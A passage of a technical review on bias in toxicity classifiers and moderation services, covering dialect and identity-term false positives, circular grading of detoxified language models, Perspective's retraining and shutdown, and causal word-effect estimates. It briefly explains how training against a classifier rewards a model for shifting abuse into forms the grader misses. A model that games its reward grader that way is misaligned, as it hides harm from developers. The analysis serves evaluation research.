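Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the false positives from four of the services, but only 6% of Perspective's. Implicit hate made up about a fifth to a quarter of the misses. The researchers disagreed with some of the labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, so the error rates in the table are approximate. The rates are also two years old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model the team tested.

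Proebsting and colleagues tested text closer to what chatbots write, including material about films and television shows. They audited five systems, among them Llama Guard and services from OpenAI and Anthropic, and measured

speech suppression for a group = the group's false positive rate / the overall false positive rate

In the invented table the overall rate is 12.5%, so the value is 0.4 for group A and 1.6 for group B. The team found values above 1 for seven of the nine identity groups it studied, including men and white people. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The systems wrongly flagged longer, creative texts less often than short user posts.

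The flagged categories followed stereotypes. The systems tended to flag harmless text about disability as self-harm, about LGBT people as sexual, and about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. A developer who corrects only the hate category would leave many of these errors in place.

Switching to another service changes who is affected. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 groups and found that they scored identical sentences very differently. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about groups defined by sexual orientation, race and gender than about those defined by education, interests or class. This may be because researchers have long studied bias involving the first three. But systems can agree and still be wrong, since all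 five services in the 2024 audit scored LGBTQ terms higher than their counterparts.

### Equal flag rates and unequal errors

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google's service and one from the company Clarifai. They used Jigsaw comments that annotators had linked to a single gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. Their main measure, demographic parity, compares how often a classifier flags each group:

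difference = |P(flagged | group 1) − P(flagged | group 2)|

Zero means equal flag rates. The second measure makes the same comparison among comments that another model rated as similarly positive or negative about the group. On both measures, OpenAI's service was the least fair, and all four services did worst on sexual orientation.

Google's service appeared the fairest, with results close to those of a baseline that flagged comments at random. It also flagged the largest share of comments. Neither measure counts errors, so a service that flagged every comment would get a perfect score. The 2024 audit, which did count errors, found that Google's service flagged 58.4% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments.

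OpenAI's service was the least fair in this study but the least biased in the word-swap test, and both results can be correct. Real comments about gay people may contain more abuse than comments about straight people, and flag rates reflect that difference as well as any bias. Swapping a word removes the difference but misses bias caused by other features of the sentence, such as its dialect.

### Dialect and image filters

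Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether dialect alone changes how filters on image generators classify prompts. They took 4,616 prompts in standard American English, about half of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 translate each into AAE and four other dialects, giving 23,080 dialect prompts. The table compares an open filter called NSFW-T with OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect.

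| English variety | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | OpenAI: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T blocked twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English, while OpenAI's service let through slightly more harmful prompts in AAE. A third filter, LatentGuard, flagged 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts in AAE than in standard English. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, but flagging more harmful prompts is an error only in that it treats the dialects unequally. LatentGuard also flagged 8.1% of harmless prompts in AAE, compared with 3.8% in standard English, which is clearly worse for AAE speakers.

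NSFW-T's errors on AAE and Chicano English probably need different repairs. For AAE, its flag rate rose by about 17 percentage points for both harmless and harmful prompts, as if it had applied a lower threshold to the dialect. A higher threshold for AAE might correct this, if the filter could reliably recognise AAE. For Chicano English, the false positive rate rose by 28 points and the detection rate by less than 5, so the filter was worse at distinguishing harmless prompts from harmful ones, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

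A filter might react to any unfamiliar text, so as a control, the team added random typos to each standard prompt until CLIP, a model that represents texts as points in a mathematical space, placed it as far from the original as the dialect version was. On average over five runs, the typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point, compared with 16.8 points for AAE and 28.2 for Chicano English. One harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

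The typo control is less decisive for the other filters. The share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught fell by 3.1 points in AAE and 4.6 points in Jamaican English, and typos alone accounted for 1.2 and 2.8 of those points. Typos also caused most of the extra false positives LatentGuard produced on AAE. The match between typos and dialect depends on distances in CLIP's space, which may differ from how unfamiliar the text is to each filter.

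A further weakness is that a model translated the prompts into dialect and no native speakers checked them. When another model translated them back into standard English, automatic scores for meaning and toxicity barely changed, so the content probably stayed the same. But this doesn't show that people who speak these dialects would write such prompts.

The audit also includes a real case in which a model performed fairly evenly across dialects but its safeguard did not. Without a filter, the toxicity of Stable Diffusion's images barely changed with the dialect of the prompt. With a safeguard called PromptGuard, which adds learned instructions to the prompt, the share of harmless prompts whose image moved away from the request was 20% in standard English, 44% in AAE and 50% in Chicano English. The audit measured this with an automatic similarity score, so some of these images may have been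 poor rather than censored.

In a final experiment, the team trained the type of model behind NSFW-T on standard English alone. Its false positive rates in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell to 0.12 points. The training and test prompts came from the same translation process, so real speech would probably be harder to learn. The experiment still suggests that a filter's developer could fix much of the problem by adding a small amount of dialect data, while a company that only rents access to the filter could not.

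### Why both errors must appear together

Sabadin and colleagues' October 2026 test covered five open systems in eleven languages. For each language, they used 882 to 973 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to reject it, and about 140 hateful sentences without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful sentences missed, in three of the languages.

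| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 4.3 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3 / 15.0 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 / 8.6 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

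The keyword list flags none of the Hindi test sentences because its Hindi entries are in a different script. Judged by false positives alone, it would seem to treat Hindi speakers best, even though it offers them no protection. The three guard models also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi while missing the most hate.

A single figure that combines the errors avoids this mistake:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + miss rate) / 2

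A system that flags nothing, flags everything or guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The keyword list scores exactly 0.5 in Hindi and 0.43 in English. The team also tried a longer English list that kept very common words. It reduced misses from 60.7% to 45.7% but raised false positives from 52.7% to 70.2%, so balanced accuracy fell to 0.42.

Changing a learned classifier's threshold makes the same trade between flagging harmless sentences and missing hateful ones. The toxicity classifier's typical score for harmless sentences was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, yet the team used a threshold of 0.5 for both. The classifier flagged 58% of the harmless Portuguese sentences and missed 25% of the hateful ones. In French, it flagged 42% and missed 54%. Separate thresholds could even out the error rates between the two languages, but neither group of speakers would get good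 screening, because in both languages the classifier was barely better than chance at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones.

Systems fell short of individual native speakers in 51 of 55 combinations, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. PolyGuard had its highest false positive rate in Arabic and missed more hate there than in any other language except Hindi.

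Some of the differences in error rates between languages are due to chance. The team calculated that if ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, testing 100 sentences in each would still produce an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst. The larger Qwen3Guard model's false positive rates differed between languages by no more than chance would produce. But its miss rates for English and Hindi differed by 68.6 points, far more than the 23.5 expected by chance.

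The guard models were tested outside their intended task, because their developers built them to judge requests to a language model under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. Two of the three authors, Sabadin and Harding, work at Tuteliq AB, which develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and the third, Kingston, advises it. They tested no Tuteliq product and used public sentences, so other researchers can check the error rates. The commercial interest matters more for their argument that systems should judge what a message does instead of how it looks, since they did not test such a system.

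### Guards that read a written policy

A guard that applies rules written by the developer could, in principle, avoid relying on another company's definition of toxicity. The guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of rules and a conversation as input, then outputs the rules that the conversation breaks. A developer who runs a forum for drag performers could write a rule that allows insults between friends.

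This works only if the guard follows the list. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so a guard that followed the policy would now pass them. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply written policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

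The policy had some effect on DynaGuard, which passed nearly everything when Li and colleagues removed every rule. When there were rules, it seems to have checked for harm but judged which texts were harmful largely from its training. A developer's exception for reclaimed slurs might therefore have little effect. Li and colleagues, who were developing a competing guard, showed that guards can fail to apply the rules they are given. They did not report results by identity group, so the test does not show whether this happens more for some groups.

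Even a guard model that follows its policy must rely on its training when the policy is too short to settle a case, and that training may have included the same skewed samples and wrong labels as an older classifier's. The category list for Llama Guard 4, as reproduced in *CourtGuard* (2026), covers hate in one sentence, which bars "hateful content toward protected groups". It doesn't specify whether a quoted slur or a joke between friends counts. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) found that language models acting as moderators misread reclaimed slurs in posts by gender-queer people.

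A detailed policy leaves more of these decisions to its author. That is an improvement if the author knows the community and publishes the rules, because people can then see and dispute a bad rule, which they cannot do with a bias in a model's weights. But the author can also be wrong, and there may be no single correct rule. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed language vary within communities and that automated moderation does not capture this variation.

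With a written policy, some of the bias therefore comes from the policy's author and some remains in the guard. A developer could measure the two parts separately. If the policy bans only the sharing of phone numbers, and the guard still flags "I am a gay man" more often than "I am a tall man", the difference comes from the guard's training. If the developer then runs the same guard on the same sentences with policies by different authors, any change in the verdicts comes from the policies.

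## Grading a model with the classifier that shaped it

After using a toxicity classifier to filter, steer or reward a model, a developer can most easily check whether it worked by running the same classifier on the model's output. This evaluation is circular because a good result shows that the model satisfies the classifier, which is what the developer trained it to do. The classifier's mistakes also count as successes.

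### How errors improve the grade

Suppose a developer filters training data with a classifier that flags "I am a gay man" as toxic. The filter removes documents containing such sentences, so the model writes fewer of them. When the developer grades the model with the same classifier, reported toxicity falls even though the model's output is no less abusive. The grading also overlooks any abuse that the filter missed. If the classifier passes "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", the remark stays in the training data, and the model can learn to write similar remarks, which the classifier also passes.

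The share of a model's texts that a grader flags is

flagged share = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Here t is the share of texts that are actually abusive, m is the grader's miss rate on those texts, and f is its false positive rate on the rest. The developer wants t to fall. But the flagged share also falls if the model avoids harmless phrasings that the grader wrongly flags, which lowers f, or if its abuse takes forms that the grader misses, which raises m. Training against a classifier rewards all three changes, and the classifier's own score can't distinguish them. A grader whose errors fall on different texts would mainly measure the change in t.

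In the invented example below, two models each write 10,000 replies to questions about family life. The classifier flags 1% of harmless replies that don't mention gay people, 20% of harmless replies that do, and 60% of abusive replies.

| | Model that mentions gay people | Model that never does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies mentioning gay people | 2,000 | 0 |
| Other harmless replies | 8,000 | 9,800 |
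| Abusive replies | 0 | 200 |
| Replies flagged | 480 | 218 |
| Flagged share | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Chance of at least one flag in 25 replies | 71% | 42% |

The model that never mentions gay people gets the better grade, though it is the only one that writes abuse. The last row shows the chance that at least one of 25 outputs is flagged, a common way to report results on RealToxicityPrompts. If the flags are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, where p is the flagged share, so even a modest false positive rate can make a harmless model look toxic most of the time.

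### Circular grading in published experiments

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested a clear case of circular grading as a baseline for their own method. They scored a large collection of web pages with Perspective and trained GPT-2 further on the least toxic 2%, a technique called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT). Perspective then graded the retrained model's output. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening scored 0.5 or more for toxicity fell from 52% to 36%.

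The figure for DExperts was 13%, and the grading was less circular. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores, but its two steering models learned from comments that people labelled for a Jigsaw competition. Those labels still reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, as Perspective does.

Liu and colleagues knew that Perspective was unreliable, so they also asked online workers to compare pairs of continuations. The workers rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points. This margin isn't comparable to the fall from 52% to 13%, which measures the share of openings that led to at least one flagged continuation in 25. When that share is 52%, the share of all continuations that Perspective flags could be only 3%. The workers' ratings confirmed the improvement, and their smaller margin doesn't imply that Perspective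 exaggerated it. The workers did not check whether harmless mentions of any group had become rarer.

Researchers still use this kind of evaluation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) applied the original DExperts models to the smallest GPT-2 and graded the output with Perspective. After harmless openings, about 4.2% of the unsteered model's continuations scored above 0.5. With DExperts none did, which they report as a safety rate of 100%. On openings from ToxiGen, which are designed to draw out subtle hate, the safety rate with DExperts was 98.5%.

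The second figure is a poor measure of subtle hate, because Perspective misses most of it. At the error rates that the 2024 audit of moderation services found on ToxiGen, a model that wrote something hateful one time in ten would still get a safety rate of about 96.5%.

Detoxify has also been used both to train a model and to grade it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had a small Gemma model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. As a baseline for another method, they used Detoxify to pick the least and most toxic reply to each comment and trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. By Detoxify's scores, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%, measured on 100 new comments after a single training run. Some of the fall is probably real, but the experiment cannot show how much.

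Perspective also graded CFL, the causal method mentioned earlier, and a newer one described in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026).

### A review of 241 papers

To find out how much researchers had relied on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and followed citations from the datasets they found. They identified 241 papers that used or studied the service.

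| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline to compare with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

More of the counted papers used Perspective to grade language models than to filter the models' data. Each paper appears in only one category, so the counts don't show how many did both. The counts also understate Jigsaw's influence, because most of the papers the team read and excluded had used Jigsaw's public datasets without using Perspective to score anything.

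Hartmann and colleagues argue that this reliance confirms errors instead of catching them. A model that has inherited Perspective's biases does well on a test scored by Perspective, because the test has the same biases. The 83 comparisons with other classifiers are also a weaker check than they seem. When the test measures toxicity, its labels usually come from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a high score shows only that Perspective reproduces the scheme, which may itself be wrong.

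The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify it and that their case rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing the improvement measured by the classifier used in training with that measured by informed people.

Grading a model with the classifier that shaped it can also make the model look worse than it is. In the DeepMind experiment, human raters found that most of the texts Perspective scored as most toxic after strong detoxification were harmless, so its scores overstated how much severe toxicity remained.

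### A grader that changed without notice

Even researchers who used Perspective only for grading could get misleading comparisons, because Jigsaw kept retraining it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the same texts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

The published scores for the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts dated from 2020 or earlier. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the openings in February 2023, about 10,000 that had counted as toxic no longer did, while only 232 moved the other way. They describe this as a 49% fall in toxic openings, though the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The change was larger at the top of the scale. RealToxicityPrompts included 25,000 full sentences chosen because they scored 0.75 or more, and only 5,228 still did after rescoring.

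The team also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that adds new models over time. HELM kept each model's original scores, so its ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. The benchmark was only about six months old, but rescoring changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models. This changed the rank of 24, because a model that moves up or down displaces others. The same output from OpenAI's text-curie-001 ranked 23rd instead of 35th, where first is the least toxic.

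The same problem affected research on detoxification. The 2022 paper on a method called UDDIA scored that method's output but copied the scores of competing methods from the 2021 DExperts paper. When the same UDDIA text was rescored with the newer version of Perspective, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored every method with the same version, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than first reported, and DAPT did better.

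Some of the changes corrected false positives. Openings that lost their toxic label often contained the words "black", "white" or "sex", and some of the largest drops in score involved foreign names. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and an opening that named Ajay Singh's mother, Jagmato Devi, fell from 0.84 to 0.01.

These corrections did not help models whose developers had already filtered data with the older version. If the filter removed pages about Indonesian football, the newer version would no longer flag sentences about the subject, but it would not detect that the model rarely wrote any. A later version of the same classifier is therefore only a slightly more independent grader.

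### What the closure of Perspective changes

Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore old outputs with the current version of Perspective before comparing them with new ones. This will become impossible when Jigsaw shuts Perspective down on December 31, 2026. Researchers will then be unable to check a published score by repeating it, or to place a new model on the same scale as an old one. Comparing a new score from another classifier with an old Perspective score would repeat HELM's mistake, with classifiers that differ more than two versions of Perspective do. Jigsaw says other tools inspired by Perspective exist, but offers no direct help with moving to them.

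Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, HateCheck and the sentence templates by Dixon and colleagues. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets.

The archive gives researchers a fixed baseline that they can cite in benchmarks. They can run a new classifier on the same texts to see where it differs from Perspective, and they can still count how often the 2026 version wrongly flagged each identity term in HateCheck.

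But the archive doesn't show why the errors occurred. If Perspective scored harmless AAE too high, the cause could have been a skewed sample, wrong labels or the definition of toxicity. Finding out which would require the training data, the annotators' instructions and information about who the annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines.

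Researchers will also be unable to experiment on Perspective after it closes. They found much of its bias by changing a word in a text and scoring it again, but they will then be limited to the pairs of texts already in the archive. Someone could train a new classifier to imitate the archived scores, but it would also learn Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison.

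### Whether a second classifier helps

Hartmann and colleagues propose that no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it. Taken literally, this rule would allow a developer to filter with Perspective and grade with Detoxify. Detoxify could expose some of Perspective's quirks, such as a high score for "spiccato", but it would be less likely to expose errors in the human labels. If Jigsaw's annotators marked harmless AAE as offensive, both classifiers can learn to do the same, and their agreement could then be mistaken for evidence that the text is offensive. For the grading to be independent, the second classifier therefore needs to be trained on independent annotations as well as being different software.

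A recent check shows both the value and the limits of grading with more classifiers. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) describes ways to select training updates when a model is rewarded for producing less toxic text. Its original results relied on one classifier, so the team regraded the final models with three more, including the one that had supplied the reward and two trained on Jigsaw's comments. Under all four classifiers, two variants of the method produced roughly a tenth as much toxicity as standard reinforcement learning. A third variant reduced toxicity about fourfold under the original classifier but tenfold under the two trained on Jigsaw's data.

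The first result is unlikely to be a quirk of one classifier. But if all four classifiers wrongly flag a harmless phrasing, the model's using it less would have contributed to the improvement under each one. The comparison also includes no results by group.

Classifiers with different origins often disagree, as Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, found when they studied bias in toxicity benchmarks. By bias they mean that results depend on how a test is set up, not that it treats groups unequally. They graded the same replies from five models with the classifiers belonging to four benchmarks, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

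kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Most pairs of classifiers scored below 0.2. Perspective and a classifier trained to detect the subtle hate in ToxiGen reached 0.331 on replies to RealToxicityPrompts. If each flagged 5% of those replies, they would agree on about 94% of them, but each would flag only 36% of the replies the other flagged. Gugg and colleagues suspect that even this modest agreement reflects shared training data or similar design rather than a real consensus about harm.

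The low scores for other pairs are less worrying than they look, because the classifiers measured different things. One checked whether a model had refused a request, and another checked whether it had carried out a harmful one. A polite answer to a dangerous question can fail both tests without being toxic.

The team also changed the benchmarks' tasks. When Mistral-7B summarised hateful ToxiGen statements instead of replying to them, the classifier flagged 34.3% of its outputs, up from 1.4%. The instructions were to capture the statement's intent, so an accurate summary would often repeat the hateful claim. The higher flag rate therefore doesn't show that the model had become more harmful in a way developers should correct.

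When Gugg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite toxic openings in the vocabulary of finance, the share of Mistral's continuations that Perspective flagged fell from 5.9% to 0.9%. They conclude that technical vocabulary makes classifiers miss toxic text. The vocabulary may also have led Mistral to write less toxic text, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations without human judgements of the continuations.

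Before relying on a second classifier to grade the model, a developer could test whether its errors are independent of the first's by running both on sentences that members of the relevant community have judged harmless. If each classifier wrongly flags 20% of the sentences and the errors are independent, their flags will overlap on about 4% of the sentences. If they overlap on 15%, the classifiers share most of their mistakes, and the second adds little.

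### What human graders add

People can separately judge qualities that a single score combines. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) compared two ways for a language model to rewrite harmful sentences. In one, the model changed only the words marked as harmful, and in the other, it could rewrite the whole sentence. All 31 annotators compared both versions of 60 sentences without knowing which method had produced them.

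More annotators preferred the full rewrite for 39 sentences and the local edit for 15, with no clear preference for the other six. The full rewrite's lead came from the milder sentences, where it was preferred for 26 and the local edit for one. Among sentences that Park had classed as strongly harmful, the full rewrite was preferred for 13 and the local edit for 14. The most common reason annotators gave for preferring the local edit was that the full rewrite had changed too much, and the most common reason for preferring the full rewrite was that the local edit had left harm in place.

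The automatic graders missed this difference. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judged the same 60 pairs and also preferred full rewrites overall, but their preferences barely changed between strong and mild sentences. Park also scored 30 of the pairs with a formula:

score = λ × fall in Perspective's toxicity score + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

The local edit won 86.7% of comparisons when only similarity counted (λ = 0) and 23.3% when only toxicity counted (λ = 1). A researcher could therefore make either method win by choosing λ. The human comparison is more informative, but it covers one small language model, and nobody independently checked the division into strong and mild sentences. The study shows that human graders notice problems that automatic graders miss. It doesn't show that human graders are less biased, because Park doesn't report results by the group a sentence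 targets.

Human graders can bring back the original bias if they resemble the people who labelled the training data. Replacing the classifier with workers who know nothing about the dialect, like the control group in Sap and colleagues' experiment, would keep the source of the label bias. Graders who know the dialect, or belong to the community the text is about, provide a more independent check.

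Even ideal graders can judge only the texts they see. In the invented example, they would pass the 2,000 harmless mentions of gay people and catch the other model's 200 abusive replies. If that second model stopped writing abuse, both models would get perfect grades, even though the second would still never mention gay people. To find the omission, a developer would have to ask both models about gay couples and their families and count how often each gives a useful answer.

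## What a causal estimate made with a biased classifier measures

A developer can try to correct the classifier's scores instead of looking for better graders. With co-occurrence bias, a classifier treats a word as toxic because it often appears in toxic sentences. Causal methods seem suited to correcting this because they are designed to separate a factor's effect from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. But several of these methods use a toxicity classifier to measure the effect, so they estimate how a word changes the classifier's score, which can differ from how it changes the harmfulness of the sentence.

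### One sentence with one word replaced

The simplest measure of a word's link to toxicity involves no causal reasoning. Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, define it as a share:

share(w) = toxic sentences containing w / all sentences containing w

This share was about 58% for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used. It reflects the rest of the text in those comments as well as the word itself.

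To isolate the word's effect, a researcher can change the word and keep the rest of the sentence. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *CFL*, which introduced the training method of that name, with the sentence "Gender1 people are stupid", where "Gender1" stands for a gender. Perspective scored it 0.92. They then replaced the first word with alternatives, which a model such as BERT can generate. "Gender2 people are stupid" scored 0.90 and "Many people are stupid" scored 0.86, an average of 0.88, so "Gender1" added 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" gave an average of 0.05, so "stupid" added 0.87.

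Changing the word is an intervention, each altered sentence is a counterfactual text, and the difference in score is the word's treatment effect in that sentence. Averaging over many sentences gives the average treatment effect (ATE):

ATE(w) = average of [f(s) − average of f(s′)]

Here s is a sentence containing the word w, s′ is a copy with w replaced, and f is the classifier's score.

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that this problem can disappear when researchers study a classifier, because they can run it on both versions of a text. To learn how people would judge the two versions, researchers still have to ask them.

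A structural causal model makes the difference explicit by giving an equation for each variable. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, draw a diagram that amounts to these three:

word = g(writer's intention, chance)

rest of sentence = h(writer's intention, chance)

reader's label = k(word, rest of sentence, chance)

A hostile writer is more likely to use both an identity term and an insult, so the term and the label "toxic" are correlated even if readers react only to the insult. An intervention replaces the first equation with a fixed value, such as word = "gay", and leaves the other two unchanged. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) describes how researchers also use such models to separate direct from total effects.

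A classifier adds a fourth equation, score = f(word, rest of sentence). Replacing a word and rerunning the classifier shows how f responds to the word but gives no information about k.

### Why the classifier's error remains

Let r(s) be the reference judgement of a sentence, such as the share of informed readers who would call it toxic, and let e(s) be the classifier's error. Then, by definition,

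f(s) = r(s) + e(s)

The effect of a word on f is therefore its effect on r plus its effect on e. Averages add in the same way:

ATE of f = ATE of r + ATE of e

The table applies this to one pair of sentences, with invented numbers.

| | Score f | Reference r | Error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man." | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| "I am a tall man." | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Effect of "gay" | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

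The error of 0.05 that both sentences share cancels out. So does the toxicity of any insult in the surrounding words, which is why the ATE is a better measure than the share of toxic sentences. But any penalty the classifier has learned for "gay" itself remains, because only one of the two sentences contains the word.

The classifier learned that penalty from the same kind of skewed data that the causal method is supposed to correct for. Bansal and Sharma tested how much this matters by adding an artificial marker word to Civil Comments and altering the labels so that the marker's true effect was 0.10. They then trained a classifier and estimated the effect by comparing its predictions with and without the marker. When the marker and one kind of comment almost always appeared together, the estimate was off by an average of 0.15 with one model and 0.08 with another. When they appeared together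 somewhat less consistently, the errors fell to about 0.01 or less.

Their own method also compares the classifier's predictions with the annotators' labels and uses the differences to correct the estimate. In the heavily skewed data, it reduced the errors to 0.06 and 0.03. They then applied it to real words in Civil Comments.

| Word | Share of comments labelled toxic | Estimated effect on the label, in percentage points |
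|---|---|---|
| guys | 58% | 0 |
| hate | 68% | 6 |
| white | 67% | 10 |
| black | 69% | 13 |
| racist | 75% | 15 |
| gay | 66% | 22 |

The correction removed the whole association between "guys" and toxicity, apparently because the word tends to appear in toxic comments without making them toxic. The effect of "gay" remained larger than that of "racist". Bansal and Sharma suggest that the annotators may have been biased against comments containing "gay" or "black". Some of the effect could also be real, since people use "gay" as an insult, or the method may not have fully separated the word from its context.

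A better causal method would not remove any bias in the annotators' labels. These labels also equal the reference judgement plus an error, so even a perfect estimate of a word's effect on them would include its effect on that error.

Social scientists face the same problem when they use classifiers to measure outcomes. *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) warned that researchers cannot treat a classifier's output as the truth. According to *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), analysing machine labels as if they were correct gives valid results only if the errors are random and average zero at every value of the variable under study, which is rarely the case.

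In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) compared Perspective's verdicts with the Civil Comments annotators' labels on 448,000 comments. The two agreed 92% of the time, but Perspective was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. Although this correlation was only 0.12, an analysis based on Perspective's verdicts found that toxicity was slightly lower in comments with more likes, a relationship that did not appear with the human labels. Because the comparison treated the annotators' labels as correct, it could not detect errors that Perspective shared with them.

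To separate the ATE of r from the ATE of e, a researcher needs reference judgements on both versions of at least some texts. Suppose a word's ATE on the classifier's score is 0.11, and community members judge 200 randomly chosen pairs and find an average effect of 0.01. The classifier's error accounts for the remaining 0.10 or so. If the effects in individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the community members' average is about 0.014, so 200 pairs would be enough to detect an error of this size.

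The reference judgements will also contain errors. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes having experts recheck a random part of the human-labelled sample. For subjective tasks, it defines the target as the label that a specified review procedure would produce, not as an objective truth. For toxicity, the procedure would have to state who judges the text and what they know about its author.

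### How averaging can hide a penalty

Many classifiers add up the evidence in a text as log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), then convert the total to a score f between 0 and 1. If a classifier adds 1.5 to the log-odds whenever a certain harmless word appears, it multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 4.5. This addition changes the score much less when the score is near 0 or 1 than when it is near the middle.

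| Rest of the sentence | Score without the word | Score with the word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.058 |
| Harmless | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.318 |

If 80% of the sentences containing the word are toxic for other reasons, its ATE is

0.8 × 0.058 + 0.2 × 0.318 = 0.11

Replacing the share of toxic sentences with the ATE does not change the classifier, and the word still raises a harmless sentence's score from 0.18 to close to the flagging threshold of 0.5. The replacement appears to remove most of the bias because the share is 0.80 and the ATE is below 0.25, the upper bound that Madhavan and Wadhawan derive for words that merely accompany toxicity.

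The ATE would be even lower if more of the contexts were toxic. With the same penalty, it is 0.19 if half the contexts are toxic and 0.07 if 95% are. A word that mostly appears in abuse can therefore have a reassuringly low ATE even though the classifier penalises it heavily in harmless sentences.

Part of the problem is which sentences the estimate averages over. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the average effect on texts that already have a feature from the average effect on texts that lack it. The CFL formula uses only sentences that already contain the word. In the example, the word raises the scores of those sentences by an average of 0.11. Adding it to the sentences that lack it would raise their scores by an average of 0.29, if 10% of those sentences are toxic.

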